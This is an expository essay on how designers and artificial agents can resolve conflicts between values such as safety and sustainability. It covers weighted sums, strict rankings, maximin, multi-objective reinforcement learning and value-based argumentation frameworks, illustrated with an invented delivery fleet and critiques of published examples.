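Some analysts leave a value unpriced. In his 1959 analysis of the Dutch Delta plan, the economist Jan Tinbergen treated safety from floods as something money could not express. A government could still see from his other figures what the extra safety would cost, and ask whether it was worth that much. But the analysis ignored ecology. If neither of two conflicting values has a price, a cost-benefit analysis cannot choose between them.

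### Weights

A designer who distrusts prices can trade the values directly. The usual method is to score each option on each value, multiply the scores by weights and add them up. The fleet already has scores between 0 and 1 on both values. With a weight w on sustainability and 1 − w on safety, the totals are:

$$A = w,\qquad B = 1-w,\qquad C = 0.7\,w + 0.83\,(1-w)$$

Rule C wins for any w between about 0.19 and 0.74, so the council doesn't need an exact weight. Below that range rule B wins, and above it rule A wins.

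A weight of 0.19 is hard to interpret, but it corresponds to an exchange rate between energy and near-misses. Rule C uses 600 kWh more than rule A for each additional near-miss it prevents. Moving from C to B uses another 7,000 kWh for each additional near-miss prevented. Rule C is therefore best if the city is willing to use between 600 and 7,000 kWh to prevent a near-miss. Residents can discuss that range more easily than a number between 0 and 1.

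With fixed weights, the exchange rate between two values stays the same everywhere. But people may give up more for a safety improvement when a car is dangerous than when it is already very safe. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers automated driving, adds that the best weights may vary with the context or the manoeuvre. Some of the formulas it surveys add up safety, progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules without weights. This is still a choice of weights, because it gives safety the same weight as progress.

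A subtler problem comes from the scores. Suppose the city considers only rules A and B and sets w at 0.6. Rule A then leads B by 0.6 to 0.4. Now someone proposes rule D, a longer route that uses 5.0 kWh per trip and leads to 2 near-misses. It is no better than B in anything. But the worst energy use on the list is now 5.0 kWh instead of 3.0, so the city has to recalculate the sustainability scores:

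| Rule | Sustainability, A and B only | Sustainability with D | Safety | Total, A and B only | Total with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| D | – | 0 | 1 | – | 0.4 |

Rule B now leads A by 0.8 to 0.6. Adding D reversed their order, although neither rule has changed and nobody would choose D. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It also lets anyone who can add options influence the result without changing the weights.

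The reversal happens because the weight of 0.6 applies to the whole range of energy use across the listed rules. Rule D triples that range, so each kWh counts a third as much. The implied exchange rate rises from about 1,100 to about 3,300 kWh per near-miss, passing the rate of about 1,700 at which A and B tie. The city can prevent this by fixing the ends of the scale in advance or by choosing the exchange rate directly. With a fixed rate of 1,100 kWh per near-miss, A stays ahead of B whatever other rules are listed.

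Some compromises also never rank first under a weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose the city had only A, B and a rule E with 2.6 kWh and 5 near-misses, which scores 0.4 on sustainability and 0.5 on safety. At equal weights, E gets 0.45 while A and B each get 0.5, and at any other weights either A or B is further ahead. This does no harm for a fleet, because using A for half the trips and B for the rest would lead to the same 5 near-misses with only 2.5 kWh. But a government deciding whether to build a dam cannot mix its options this way, and it might have good reason to want the compromise.

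### Strict rankings, weakest links and minimum levels

Under a strict ranking, lower-ranked values only break ties, so designers don't have to decide how much of one value to give up for another. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) suggests a strict ranking for systems with a critical safety requirement.

Such a ranking makes the top value a dictator in Arrow's sense. Suppose the vehicles could take the ring road at walking pace, which would cut near-misses from 2 to 1.9 and raise energy use to 9.0 kWh. A city that ranked safety first would have to use another 60,000 kWh to prevent a tenth of a near-miss. The lower values count only when options tie on the higher ones, which rarely happens when measurements are precise. One remedy is to set a threshold for each value and ignore improvements beyond it. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* describes a driving program that ranks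 lane changes, safety, traffic rules and comfort with such thresholds.

The maximin rule selects the option whose lowest score is highest. Montes and Sierra used it when they searched for tax norms with the highest degree of compatibility between equality and fairness. For the fleet, it selects C, whose lower score is 0.7, while A and B each have a score of 0. The rule requires only level commensurability, but even that is demanding, since someone has to judge whether 0.7 on sustainability really is worse than 0.83 on safety.

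Maximin can also rule out an excellent trade. Suppose a small change to rule C raised its energy use from 2.30 to 2.31 kWh and cut its near-misses from 3 to 2. Its sustainability score would fall from 0.70 to 0.69, so a city using maximin would keep the old version, even though the change would prevent a near-miss for an extra 100 kWh. Maximin makes most sense when a designer mainly wants to avoid doing badly on any value.

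Another approach is satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon. The designer sets a minimum level for each value and accepts any option that meets them all, as McLinden and Didion did for refrigerants. If the city allows at most 2.5 kWh and 4 near-misses, only rule C passes. Satisficing needs no common scale, but it only sorts options into acceptable and unacceptable, so several options may pass, or none.

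It also treats a narrow miss like a large one. A rule with 2.0 kWh and 4.1 near-misses would fail, although many people would prefer it to one with 2.5 kWh and 4.0. The source of the limits therefore matters a lot. A limit from a law or a safety code at least has a justification outside the decision, but a city that sets a limit after seeing the options may just be making sure that its preferred option wins.

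### Changing the values or the options

Designers can also try to remove the conflict by specifying the values differently, since most values have more than one reasonable specification and some specifications conflict less than others. In Van de Poel's example, an automatic seat belt that stops the car from starting unless the driver wears it is safest, but seems to restrict freedom. Even a warning sound reduces freedom if freedom means the absence of any constraint, but if it means the ability to make considered choices, a warning may help a forgetful driver act as he intended. Van de Poel thinks even the automatic belt could respect freedom in the second sense, provided the driver chose it or endorses the law that requires it.

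Respecification worked for refrigerators, where safety came to mean a low risk of explosion for the whole appliance, but it can also hide a loss. If the city redefined sustainability as low carbon emissions and charged its vehicles with solar power, the ring road would look almost as sustainable as the short road. But it would still use an extra 10,000 kWh, and if other residents could have used that power, the new definition would leave out their loss. A fair test is whether people who cared about the value under its old definition would agree that the new one covers what they cared about.

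New options can ease a conflict without redefining anything, as the storm barrier in the Eastern Scheldt did. Value-sensitive designers guide their search for such options by looking for "value dams", features that some stakeholders strongly oppose because of their values, and "value flows", features that many support. Environmentalists opposed closing the estuary completely, and the government's water agency opposed leaving it without a dam. A barrier that could open and close avoided both outcomes. Such a search produces better choices, but the city still needs one of the other methods if no option is best by every value.

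### Agents that learn from several rewards

A person can compare a few rules, but an agent that learns its own behaviour may have thousands of possible ways to act, too many to list. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives the agent a separate reward for each value. A policy is a way of behaving that specifies an action for every state.

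Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, tested the approach on a small game. An agent on its way to work finds garbage blocking its path. It can throw the garbage aside, which may hit another agent, or lose time by carrying it to a bin. One reward measures progress towards the agent's own goal. The other, for civility, combines penalties for breaking a norm with credit for praiseworthy acts. Three policies are best for some weighting of the two:

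| Policy | Own goal | Civility | Best when the weight on civility is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore civility and throw the garbage aside | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Obey the norm against throwing it at the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Take it to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The researchers wanted the agent to use the bin, so they set the weight at 7.1, just above the value of 7 at which the last two policies tie. A standard learning program then learned to use the bin, and its results settled within 1,500 of the 5,000 training rounds. The threshold of 7 depends on the sizes of the rewards and doesn't mean that civility is seven times as important as getting to work.

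Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, extended the method to several values in a strict order. As *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) observes, most work of this kind has an agent pursue a nonmoral goal under ethical constraints. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues instead treat the agent's own goal as one more value, "achievement", which may never come first. Their program works in three steps:

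1. It finds all the policies that are best for some set of positive weights.
2. It picks the policy that is best by the strict order of values.
3. It calculates weights under which this policy earns more than any other.

The agent can then learn from a single weighted reward. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that weights can reproduce a strict order of values whenever the environment has finitely many states and actions. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* points out that weights cannot do this in general, because no single scale can represent a strict order over a continuous range of outcomes. With two values, the program takes each alternative to the chosen policy and divides what it gains on the lower value by what it loses on the higher one. Any weight on the higher value that exceeds the largest of these ratios preserves the order.

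The same calculation works for the invented fleet. If safety strictly comes first, rule B wins. Compared with B, rule C saves 7,000 kWh for the one near-miss it adds, and rule A saves about 1,700 kWh for each near-miss it adds. Any weight above 7,000 kWh per near-miss therefore also makes B win. If the city added the ring road at walking pace as an option, the weight needed to match the strict ranking would rise to 600,000 kWh per near-miss, so the weights are valid only for the options used to calculate them.

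The researchers tried the program on a simulated car in a small grid of streets. The car has to reach its destination without hitting pedestrians, who move partly at random, or driving over bumpy ground. It loses 10 points for each collision or bump, gains 14 points on arrival, and loses a point for each step before that. Safety ranks first, comfort second and achievement last. The program's first step found 14 policies. The chosen policy scores 6 for achievement and avoids every collision and bump. A policy that maximised only achievement would score 10 for it, but would lose 20 points on one of the other values and 7.5 on the other (the paper is inconsistent about which is which).

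Achievement, the least important value, has the largest weight in the final reward, at 1, and the other two values have weights of 0.75 and 0.55. Reading the weights as priorities would therefore get the priorities backwards. Other weights would also work. The program selects weights that minimise the chosen policy's total reward, but with no collisions or bumps that total is 6 whatever the weights on safety and comfort.

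*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the order of the values changes how the car behaves. Reordering them adds little computing time, since nearly all of that time goes into the first step. Computing time rises steeply as values are added. In an artificial grid with sides of length seven, the 2023 program took about 6 seconds with four values, 12 minutes with six and almost five hours with seven. Much of the increase arose because each new value also added a dimension to the grid, multiplying the number of states by seven.

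The method guarantees that the best policy for the agent to learn is the one the strict order selects. It therefore has the same faults as a strict order. For example, this car would accept any delay to avoid a single bump. The guarantee also covers only the rewards as the designer wrote them. If the safety reward penalises only collisions, the car has no reason to keep more than a few centimetres away from a pedestrian.

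### Agents that track neglected values

People rarely rank their values once and for all. Someone on a diet may eat cake on a birthday and still walk to the shop to buy it. Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, in *No Pizza for You*, built an agent that behaves more like this. For each value it keeps a current level of satisfaction, which decays if nothing promotes the value, and a target. The further a value falls below its target, the more it counts. The agent chooses the plan that minimises

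$$\sum_{v} s_v\,\big(\max\{T_v-S_v,\;0\}\big)^2$$

where T is the target for value v, S is the level after the plan and s is the value's relevance to the present goal. Squaring makes a badly neglected value far more urgent than a slightly neglected one. A value above its target adds nothing.

The example is a care robot that chooses a meal for an elderly person. All four values have a target of 100 and equal relevance. The current levels are 110 for desire (what the person would like to eat), 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. The agent can order pizza from a local shop or from a cheaper, less sustainable multinational, heat a frozen meal or make toast. The figures for local pizza are averages, because the trip is on foot in good weather and by car in bad. The last column applies the formula to the published numbers:

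| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Sum of squared shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 9,521 |
| Multinational's pizza | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 11,150 |
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | 6,554 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 7,641 |

Cranefield and colleagues report that the program chose the local pizza in about a quarter of a second. By their formula, however, the frozen meal is clearly better. The pizza's main attraction is that the person wants it, but desire is already above its target. Either the published numbers or the program must differ from the description. They also report that the program chooses the frozen meal if all four values are equally important, the multinational's pizza if wealth matters somewhat more and sustainability not at all, and toast if wealth overrides everything.

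The error does not undermine the idea, which suits values that people satisfy over time. For example, a large meal today can make up for a light one yesterday. The fleet could treat energy the same way, with a monthly budget that lets vehicles take longer routes after a week of low energy use.

A running total is appropriate when the same people receive the gains and the losses, or when only the sum matters, as with emissions. It is a poor guide to what an agent owes each person it meets, so it does not suit safety. If the fleet had gone a month without a near-miss, its safety level would be above target and safety would stop counting. The vehicles would then start to drive past the school to save energy, although a child crossing the road today gains nothing from last month's record.

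### Values that resist trade

All the methods with a common unit assume that enough of one value can make up for a loss of another. The philosopher Joseph Raz denied this for some values. In his view, refusing to trade a friendship for money is part of valuing a friend, and someone who would consider betraying a friend for a large enough sum did not have much of a friendship. Better measurement would therefore not produce an exchange rate between the two. Values that lack such a common scale are called incommensurable.

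Psychologists have found similar attitudes outside friendship. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca call values that people refuse to trade "protected", and Philip Tetlock calls trades involving such values "taboo". A parent may well reject such a trade if a council announces how many kilowatt-hours a near-miss outside the school is worth.

The refusal cannot be absolute, though. The ring road also has near-misses, and the city could prevent them all by abolishing the fleet. If it keeps the fleet, it accepts some danger for the sake of deliveries, whether or not it states a rate. A defender of Raz could reply that choosing does not require a rate, since people choose between a career and a friendship without measuring one in units of the other. That is true of a single choice, but a fleet makes thousands. A city that uses 7,000 kWh to prevent a near-miss on one street but refuses to use 600 kWh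 to prevent one on another could prevent more near-misses with the same energy.

Van de Poel takes up the suggestion that protected values may correspond to moral duties, each requiring a minimum level of the value. People may trade the value above that level, but below it no gain in other values makes up for the loss. This would explain why people refuse some trades and accept others. In the procedure he builds on this idea, designers first exclude options that violate a clear moral duty, then look for new options, and finally trade the values directly among the options that remain.

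Suppose the city has a duty to the schoolchildren to allow no more than 4 near-misses per 10,000 trips. That excludes rule A, however much energy it saves, and leaves B and C. The city may then choose C if it thinks that 7,000 kWh matters more than one near-miss. If the limit is 2, only B is left and there is nothing to trade. The limit can therefore determine which rule is chosen, and reasonable people may disagree about whether the duty requires 2 or 4. Van de Poel advises using only clear and uncontroversial duties at this stage.

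In *Parity and the resolution of value conflicts in design*, Kozlovski (2022) argues that the usual ways to resolve conflicts in value-sensitive design fail to account for incommensurable values. He proposes using "parity", a relation from the philosophy of value. Two options are on a par if they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

The usual argument for parity relies on small improvements. Suppose the council has studied A and B carefully and finds neither better. If they were equally good, the slightest improvement to A would make it the better rule. But cutting A's energy use from 2.00 to 1.99 kWh would probably not convince anyone that A is better. So the two rules were not equally good. A sceptic can reply that the council may not know which is better, or that "better" is too vague for such close cases.

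An agent that may choose freely between options on a par can end up with a worse rule than the one it started with. It may replace the improved version of A with B, and later replace B with the original A, since each step seems permissible. A designer can avoid this by making the agent keep to its choice until something clearly better appears. Parity then gives the council a reason to stop looking for the correct weight and take responsibility for a decision that the values do not settle.

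### Asking a person

People would still have to decide between conflicting values even if agents' predictions improved. Sifakis (2026) argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that an agent can use a model of the world to predict what might happen, but not to resolve a conflict between values. Who should resolve the conflict, and when, depends partly on how much time is available.

People can settle many conflicts in advance. *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) considers a care robot whose user refuses medication. Respecting the user's autonomy conflicts with preventing harm, and the right response may depend on how urgent the medication is. Stakeholders work through the case beforehand using a decision ladder, a diagram of the steps in the decision. The researchers ask them to imagine that they do not know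 which role they will have, so any of them might be the patient. Programmers then write the result as a rule with "defeaters", conditions that cancel it. For example, the robot might accept a refusal unless the medication is critical, in which case it would call a nurse.

The robot only carries out a choice that people have made. Townsend and colleagues do not claim that the choice will be morally correct, but someone can explain and defend it. However, nobody can foresee every case, which is the same weakness that Bench-Capon and Modgil found in written exceptions to norms.

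AIhub's *Designing value aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) describes a similar approach for traffic, called conflict-sensitive design. In one example, a vehicle has to choose between damaging property and injuring a dog. Under this approach, designers anticipate such conflicts, set priorities among the values for different contexts and specify when the vehicle should hand over control. A handover works only if the person has time to understand the situation. Someone asked to take over a second before the vehicle hits the dog may be blamed for the outcome without having had time to decide. The rule therefore has to trigger earlier, for example when the vehicle enters a street where such conflicts are likely.

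*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a system by Chaput that sorts ethical dilemmas into categories and consults its users when a dilemma belongs to an unfamiliar category. Users therefore don't have to answer the same question repeatedly. However, a dilemma that the system places in a familiar category may differ from earlier ones in a respect that the system does not record.

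The fleet's exchange rates suggest another test for when to ask, besides whether a conflict is new, since even familiar conflicts can be closely balanced and some new ones have obvious answers. Suppose the council, however it combines its members' views, agrees only that preventing a near-miss is worth between 1,000 and 5,000 kWh. Rule C is best throughout that range, so the vehicles have no reason to ask. But if roadworks force the fleet to use one road all day, it must choose between A and B, and the better rule changes at about 1,700 kWh. Because that figure lies inside the range, the council's instructions no longer determine the answer, and the fleet should ask a dispatcher before the first vehicle leaves the depot.

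## Which value an action serves

A delivery vehicle's battery shows how much energy a trip used, but no instrument shows which value the trip served. Labels, scores and weights all depend on somebody having answered that question already. The answer is often open to dispute, for four reasons:

- One action can serve several values.
- People can read one value in opposite ways.
- Circumstances can change what the action does.
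- The agent's reason for acting can differ from the action's effect.

### Four sources of doubt

*Practical reasoning using values* (Teze, Perelló-Moragues and colleagues, 2019) describes a farming region trying to make better use of its water. A policy-maker can subsidise fertiliser, control fertiliser use or modernise the irrigation. The subsidy raises both farmers' incomes and workers' salaries, so the model lists it as promoting economic development and workers' well-being. Someone who knows only that the policy-maker chose the subsidy cannot tell which of these two values the policy-maker cares about.

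The list is also incomplete, because the model records only the values that an action promotes, not those it demotes. In the model, the subsidy makes the water quality poor, and good water quality is the indicator for environmental protection. Controlling the use of fertiliser then restores the water and so promotes environmental protection. A plan that subsidises fertiliser and then controls its use therefore gets credit for all three values, and would get it even if the water had been clean at the start and the plan had only removed its own pollution.

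People can interpret the same value in opposite ways, and a longer list of value labels would not resolve this. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, give the example of a factory that pollutes a region but brings jobs and prosperity. One person defends the factory as good for the community, while another opposes it because the pollution harms the community. Both argue from the value of transcendence, which in Schwartz's scheme covers concern for other people and for nature. More measurement would not settle their dispute if they already agree on the figures for jobs and pollution.

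Splitting "community" into two values, prosperity and a healthy environment, would show the two people where they disagree but would not resolve the dispute. The word arguably hides a conflict between these values, and once the values are separated, the two people could trade one against the other by the usual methods. But they would still have to decide how much a job and how much a tonne of soot matter to the community, which is what they disagreed about in the first place.

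In the farm model, an action's effect can also depend on circumstances. The controls on fertiliser work only if somebody supervises how farmers apply it, and the policy-maker has no direct evidence of supervision. Monthly inspections of farms in a region with little rain suggest that there is supervision, while low spending on farmers' training suggests that there is none. The program accepts the first argument because it uses more information, two facts instead of one. This rule is reasonable, but the controls will not protect the water if nobody is supervising the farmers.

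Finally, an agent can do the right thing for the wrong reason. *ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) measured how often this happens in language models. It gave 12 models 107 professional dilemmas about honesty, autonomy and confidentiality, set in medicine, law, finance and national security. Three of the 12 models then compared the answers with professional codes, without knowing which model had written each answer. The recommended actions scored 95.9% on average. But the share of answers that cited the right professional rule varied from 25.6% to 76.9% between models, a difference that the actions alone would not have revealed.

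The researchers add that a model's stated reason may not reflect the process that produced its answer. Even an answer that cites the right rule is therefore only weak evidence of why the model chose the action.

An agent that does the right thing for the wrong reason can act wrongly when circumstances change. Medical guidance lets a doctor withhold information if hearing it would seriously harm the patient. An adviser who withholds it only because giving bad news is unkind would act correctly in that case, but would also withhold an ordinary diagnosis that the patient ought to hear.

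### Arguing about what a value means

Van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues at Utrecht University proposed that agents should be able to argue about which values an action serves. Their 2009 paper, *Practical reasoning using values. Giving meaning to values*, defined values as preferences and set out patterns of argument for whether something promotes a value. In *Arguing About Preferences And Decisions*, they then applied the idea to buying a house.

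They object to the plus and minus signs that Atkinson and Bench-Capon attach to changes of state. With n states and m values, a designer has to supply m × n² signs, which comes to 50,000 for 100 states and five values. If two agents disagree about one of the signs, neither can explain its own. The Utrecht model replaces the signs with four notions:

- An outcome is everything that follows from a decision and matters to the agent.
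- An attribute is a property of an outcome, such as the price of a house or its neighbourhood.
- A perspective is an ordering of outcomes from worse to better by some standard. Each value is a perspective, and so are an agent's overall preferences.
- Influence links one perspective to another. Size positively influences comfort if larger houses tend to be more comfortable, and costs negatively influence the preferences of a buyer who wants to save money.

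An agent breaks down an abstract perspective into more concrete ones until each depends on a single attribute. Comfort, for example, might consist of quietness, which depends on the neighbourhood, and size, which depends on the floor area. Arguments then run upwards through the same links. If outcome ω₂ is better than ω₁ from perspective p, and p positively influences q, then ω₂ is presumably better from q as well:

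$$\omega_1 <_p \omega_2,\;\; p \uparrow q \;\;\leadsto\;\; \omega_1 <_q \omega_2$$

The wavy arrow marks a conclusion that tends to hold but has exceptions. An opponent can deny one of the premises, argue for the opposite conclusion or point to an exception in the case at hand.

Suppose two agents, Alpha and Beta, disagree about whether a house in the city centre would be fun. For Alpha, fun means living near friends and restaurants, so a central neighbourhood promotes it. For Beta, fun means living close to nature, so the same neighbourhood demotes it. Once both have broken down the value, they can see that they disagree about what fun is, not about the house. Neither can prove the other wrong about that, but an argument can still correct an oversight, such as Alpha counting only the purchase price as a cost and forgetting taxes and heating.

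A strict ranking of values causes problems even when the meaning of each value is explicit. Alpha lives in a 60 m² house in a suburb and can buy either 50 m² in the centre for $220,000 or 100 m² in a village for $190,000. Alpha ranks costs above fun and fun above comfort. The argument that the centre is more fun defeats the argument that the suburb is quieter, but the argument from costs defeats any argument for moving based on fun or comfort, so Alpha stays. By the same reasoning, Alpha would turn down the village house, although it is larger, quieter and more central than the present one. Alpha would never buy any house, because staying costs nothing. Van der Weide and colleagues notice a similar problem, in which a house that is one dollar cheaper is preferred to one in a much better location. They suggest extending the model with distances between attribute values.

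Other researchers let agents directly attack the link between an action and a value. Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, allow arguments about which values other arguments promote. Verheij (2013), in *Arguments About Values*, uses DefLog, a logical language in which a statement can support or attack the step from one statement to another. Suppose a witness says that she saw Peter shoot George. Evidence that she is untrustworthy attacks the step from her testimony to Peter's guilt, but does not show that he is innocent. Similarly, someone can accept that a policy exists and that a value is good, but deny that the policy promotes the value.

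Verheij's example is the Dutch tax deduction for mortgage interest. A believer in free markets could argue that it distorts the housing market and inflates prices. One would expect the VVD party to hold this view, but it fiercely opposed phasing out the deduction. Verheij suggests a key reason was that the deduction mostly benefits people with high incomes and so softens the effect of their high tax rates. He models the party's preference for low taxes as an attack on the claim that the deduction harms the free market.

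That seems to be the wrong target, because a preference for low taxes is a reason to accept the harm to the market, not evidence that there is no harm. Evidence that house prices would stay the same without the deduction would properly attack the claim. This matters for artificial agents because an agent that could treat its preferences as evidence against harm could deny any harm it did for the sake of a value it ranked higher. DefLog can express both kinds of argument, so the designer has to keep them apart.

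It is also uncertain how much such arguments would influence people. *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* experimentally compares Bench-Capon's theory with ordinary people's judgements. Whether people accepted an argument depended on how important they considered the value it promoted, regardless of how they perceived the attacks between arguments. A resident who cares about safety might therefore still believe that a detour is safer after hearing a sound objection.

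### General and specific values

Breaking values down raises the question of how to compare a general value with a specific one. Teze and colleagues arrange values in a tree. In the farm example, general well-being divides into environmental protection and social well-being, and social well-being divides into economic development and workers' well-being. An action that promotes a value also promotes every value above it in the tree.

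An agent may state preferences only between siblings, which are values directly below the same parent. Ranking social well-being above economic development, for example, would compare a value with a part of itself, because an action that promotes economic development also promotes social well-being. To compare values in different branches, the program goes up the tree until it finds two ancestors that are siblings. A policy-maker who prefers environmental protection to social well-being therefore also prefers environmental protection to economic development, but has no preference between economic development and workers' well-being.

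The two sides in the factory dispute could share one such tree, with jobs and a clean environment as siblings under the good of the community, and differ only in which sibling they preferred. But the shape of the tree affects the result. If a designer moved economic development up a level, next to environmental protection, the policy-maker's preference between the two would disappear, even though the policy-maker's opinions had not changed. A tree also gives each value a single parent, whereas Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy allows several.

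### What counts as fair to a borrower

Dastani and colleagues' simulated station used "counts-as" rules to classify a passenger without a ticket as breaking a norm. Rules of this kind, which take the philosopher John Searle's form "X counts as Y in context C", can also connect norms to values. In *Governance by Glass-Box*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) accept that there is no one-to-one link between values and actions, so they tie each link to a stated context. They then turn the norms into requirements on a system's inputs and outputs, which an inspector can check even if the system is a neural network whose inner workings nobody understands.

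They illustrate this with a bank that uses a program to decide on mortgages. Fairness has at least three readings here, each with its own norms:

- Fairness between the bank and the customer could mean granting a loan if it is below 70% of what a forced sale of the house would bring in, or if the monthly payments are below 30% of the customer's expected income.
- Fairness between customers could mean giving the same decision to people in the same five-year age bracket whose monthly incomes differ by at most $100 and whose loans differ by at most $5,000.
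- Fairness over time could mean that the bank does not change its policy drastically without warning.

Privacy can conflict with fairness. Suppose a couple can afford a loan now but are expecting a child and plan to work part-time afterwards, which would cut their income to 75% of its current level. Hiding this from the bank may seem unfair, but it is a private matter. As a compromise, Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest that customers should disclose only what they already tell the tax agency. In a mortgage application, asking for only that information would count as respecting privacy.

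Aler Tubella and colleagues argue that these norms let anyone see which reading of fairness the bank has adopted, and object to it. They do not claim that the norms are the best ones. The norm for treating customers alike has a serious flaw. Suppose the applicants in one age bracket earn $2,000, $2,100, $2,200 and so on up to $6,000 a month, and all want the same loan with monthly payments of $1,200. The bank must treat each applicant like the one who earns $100 more, so it must treat all of them alike. The payments are 20% of the highest income, so the affordability norm requires the bank to lend to that applicant. It must then also lend to the applicant who earns $2,000 and would spend 60% of their income on the mortgage.

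A norm can also depend on an unstated context. An interest cap of 1.5 times the central bank's rate may work well in normal times, but Aler Tubella and colleagues note that it becomes very difficult to maintain if that rate falls to zero. The cap counted as fair only while interest rates were clearly above zero.

Stated contexts can also spare assessors many irrelevant questions. *Let it RAIN for Social Good* (2022) describes a method in which a product's features and stakeholders activate contexts, and assessors check a norm only if its context is active. In one example, human-like language becomes a transparency concern especially because the product has vulnerable users. But an error in describing the product carries over to the rest of the assessment. If nobody records that vulnerable people use the product, assessors may never examine the language it uses with them.

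### A sprinkler in dry weather and in rain

A framework from 2026 called CAVA (Contextual Argumentation for Value-based Assessment) combines contexts with arguments about values. McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues, in *CAVA*, explain it with an automatic garden sprinkler. The model has these parts:

- The options are to turn the sprinkler on or leave it off.
- The features are things the agent can observe: whether the garden gets watered and whether the sprinkler uses water.
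- The values are functioning, which depends on the first feature, and conservation, which depends on the second. Both lead to a "root value", which stands for whatever ultimately matters.
- The perspectives are preferences. Functioning prefers a watered garden, conservation prefers using no water, and the root value ranks functioning above conservation.

A CAVA context consists of conditions, a list of elements to add to the model and a list of elements to remove. It becomes active when all its conditions are true. The default context has no conditions, so it is always active. If two contexts clash, the more specific one prevails, meaning the one with all the other's conditions and at least one more. Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy adapts to a new setting by changing how important each element is, whereas a CAVA context can also change which values and features the agent considers.

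An argument consists of an option, a feature and the path from that feature up to the root value. The sprinkler has four:

| Argument | Option | Value it appeals to |
|---|---|---|
| On-functioning | On | Functioning |
| Off-functioning | Off | Functioning |
| On-conservation | On | Conservation |
| Off-conservation | Off | Conservation |

Two arguments can conflict at any value their paths share. One attacks the other if the model includes a preference at that value that does not favour the other argument. The program checks the most concrete shared value first. An argument is acceptable if it attacks every argument that attacks it.

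An option is "credulously acceptable" if at least one acceptable argument supports it. It is "sceptically acceptable" if it could also replace the other option in every acceptable argument, so that it does well on every value that still counts. McKinlay and colleagues regard a sceptically acceptable option as ideal.

In dry weather, leaving the sprinkler off leaves the garden dry, and the arguments work out as follows:

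1. On-functioning attacks off-functioning, because a watered garden is better than a dry one.
2. Off-conservation attacks on-conservation, because using no water is better than using some.
3. On-functioning attacks off-conservation, because the root value ranks functioning higher.

None of the attacked arguments can attack back. Only on-functioning is acceptable, so the sprinkler runs.

When it rains, a second context becomes active, in which the garden gets watered even if the sprinkler is off and functioning no longer ranks above conservation. The two arguments from functioning are now equally good, so both are acceptable. Off-conservation still defeats on-conservation, and without the ranking nothing defeats off-conservation. Leaving the sprinkler off therefore has an acceptable argument from each value, while turning it on has only the one from functioning. This makes off sceptically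 acceptable, so the sprinkler stays off.

The rain context needs both of its changes, the one to the outcome and the one to the ranking. If only the outcome changed, on-functioning and off-functioning would still be equally good. But because functioning would still rank above conservation, both would attack off-conservation, which could not attack back. The only acceptable arguments would be the two from functioning, one for each option. On and off would then be equally acceptable, so the sprinkler could run in the rain even though this wastes water.

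| | Ranking stays | Ranking removed |
|---|---|---|
| Garden needs the sprinkler | On | No option satisfies both values |
| Rain waters the garden | On and off tie | Off |

This ranking is stricter than the dictionary method of Serramia and colleagues. Under that method a lower-ranked value still breaks ties, so a sprinkler that ranked functioning above conservation would stay off in the rain. CAVA compares the two values regardless of whether the options differ on them. An argument from functioning therefore defeats an argument from conservation even when functioning gives no reason to prefer either option and conservation should decide.

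McKinlay and colleagues justify removing the ranking by saying that, in the rain, one should not assume functioning is necessary compared to conservation. But a gardener who would rather use water than lose the plants has the same priorities in any weather. The model therefore has to represent a change in the facts partly as a change of values.

This causes trouble when the values conflict in the rain. Suppose one flower bed lies under a roof and needs the sprinkler even when it rains. If the designer adds that bed as a feature, turning the sprinkler on is better for functioning and leaving it off is better for conservation, but there is no longer a ranking to decide between the two values.

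A simple repair would be to admit an argument for an option only if that option does better than the alternative on the feature in question. In the rain, only off-conservation would remain, so the sprinkler would stay off. In dry weather, on-functioning and off-conservation would both remain, and the sprinkler would turn on because functioning ranks above conservation. The same ranking could therefore be used all year.

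McKinlay and colleagues have not implemented CAVA, so the results for the sprinkler come from reasoning on paper. They also model the values of a single agent and leave open how several agents could use the framework to negotiate.

### A vehicle on the ring road at noon

Suppose a resident sees a vehicle from the invented delivery fleet taking the ring road at noon. The detour keeps the vehicle away from the school, which seems to promote safety. It also reduces classroom noise and leaves more room on the short road for parents' cars. But it uses an extra 1.0 kWh (also an invented figure), so it demotes sustainability.

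Whether the detour promotes safety depends on the day and on what safety means. The table uses the earlier estimates of near-misses per 10,000 trips. Its last column again counts each near-miss on the ring road five times because traffic is faster there.

| Noon on | Short road | Ring road | Ring road, counted five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A school day | 18.7 | 2 | 10 |
| A Saturday | 3.4 | 2 | 10 |

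On a school day, the ring road is safer whether all near-misses count equally or those on the ring road count five times as much. On a Saturday, it is safer with equal counting but more dangerous with the heavier weighting. The same is true for any weighting factor between 1.7 and about 9. Two residents with different ideas of safety could therefore agree about the detour on school days but disagree on Saturdays.

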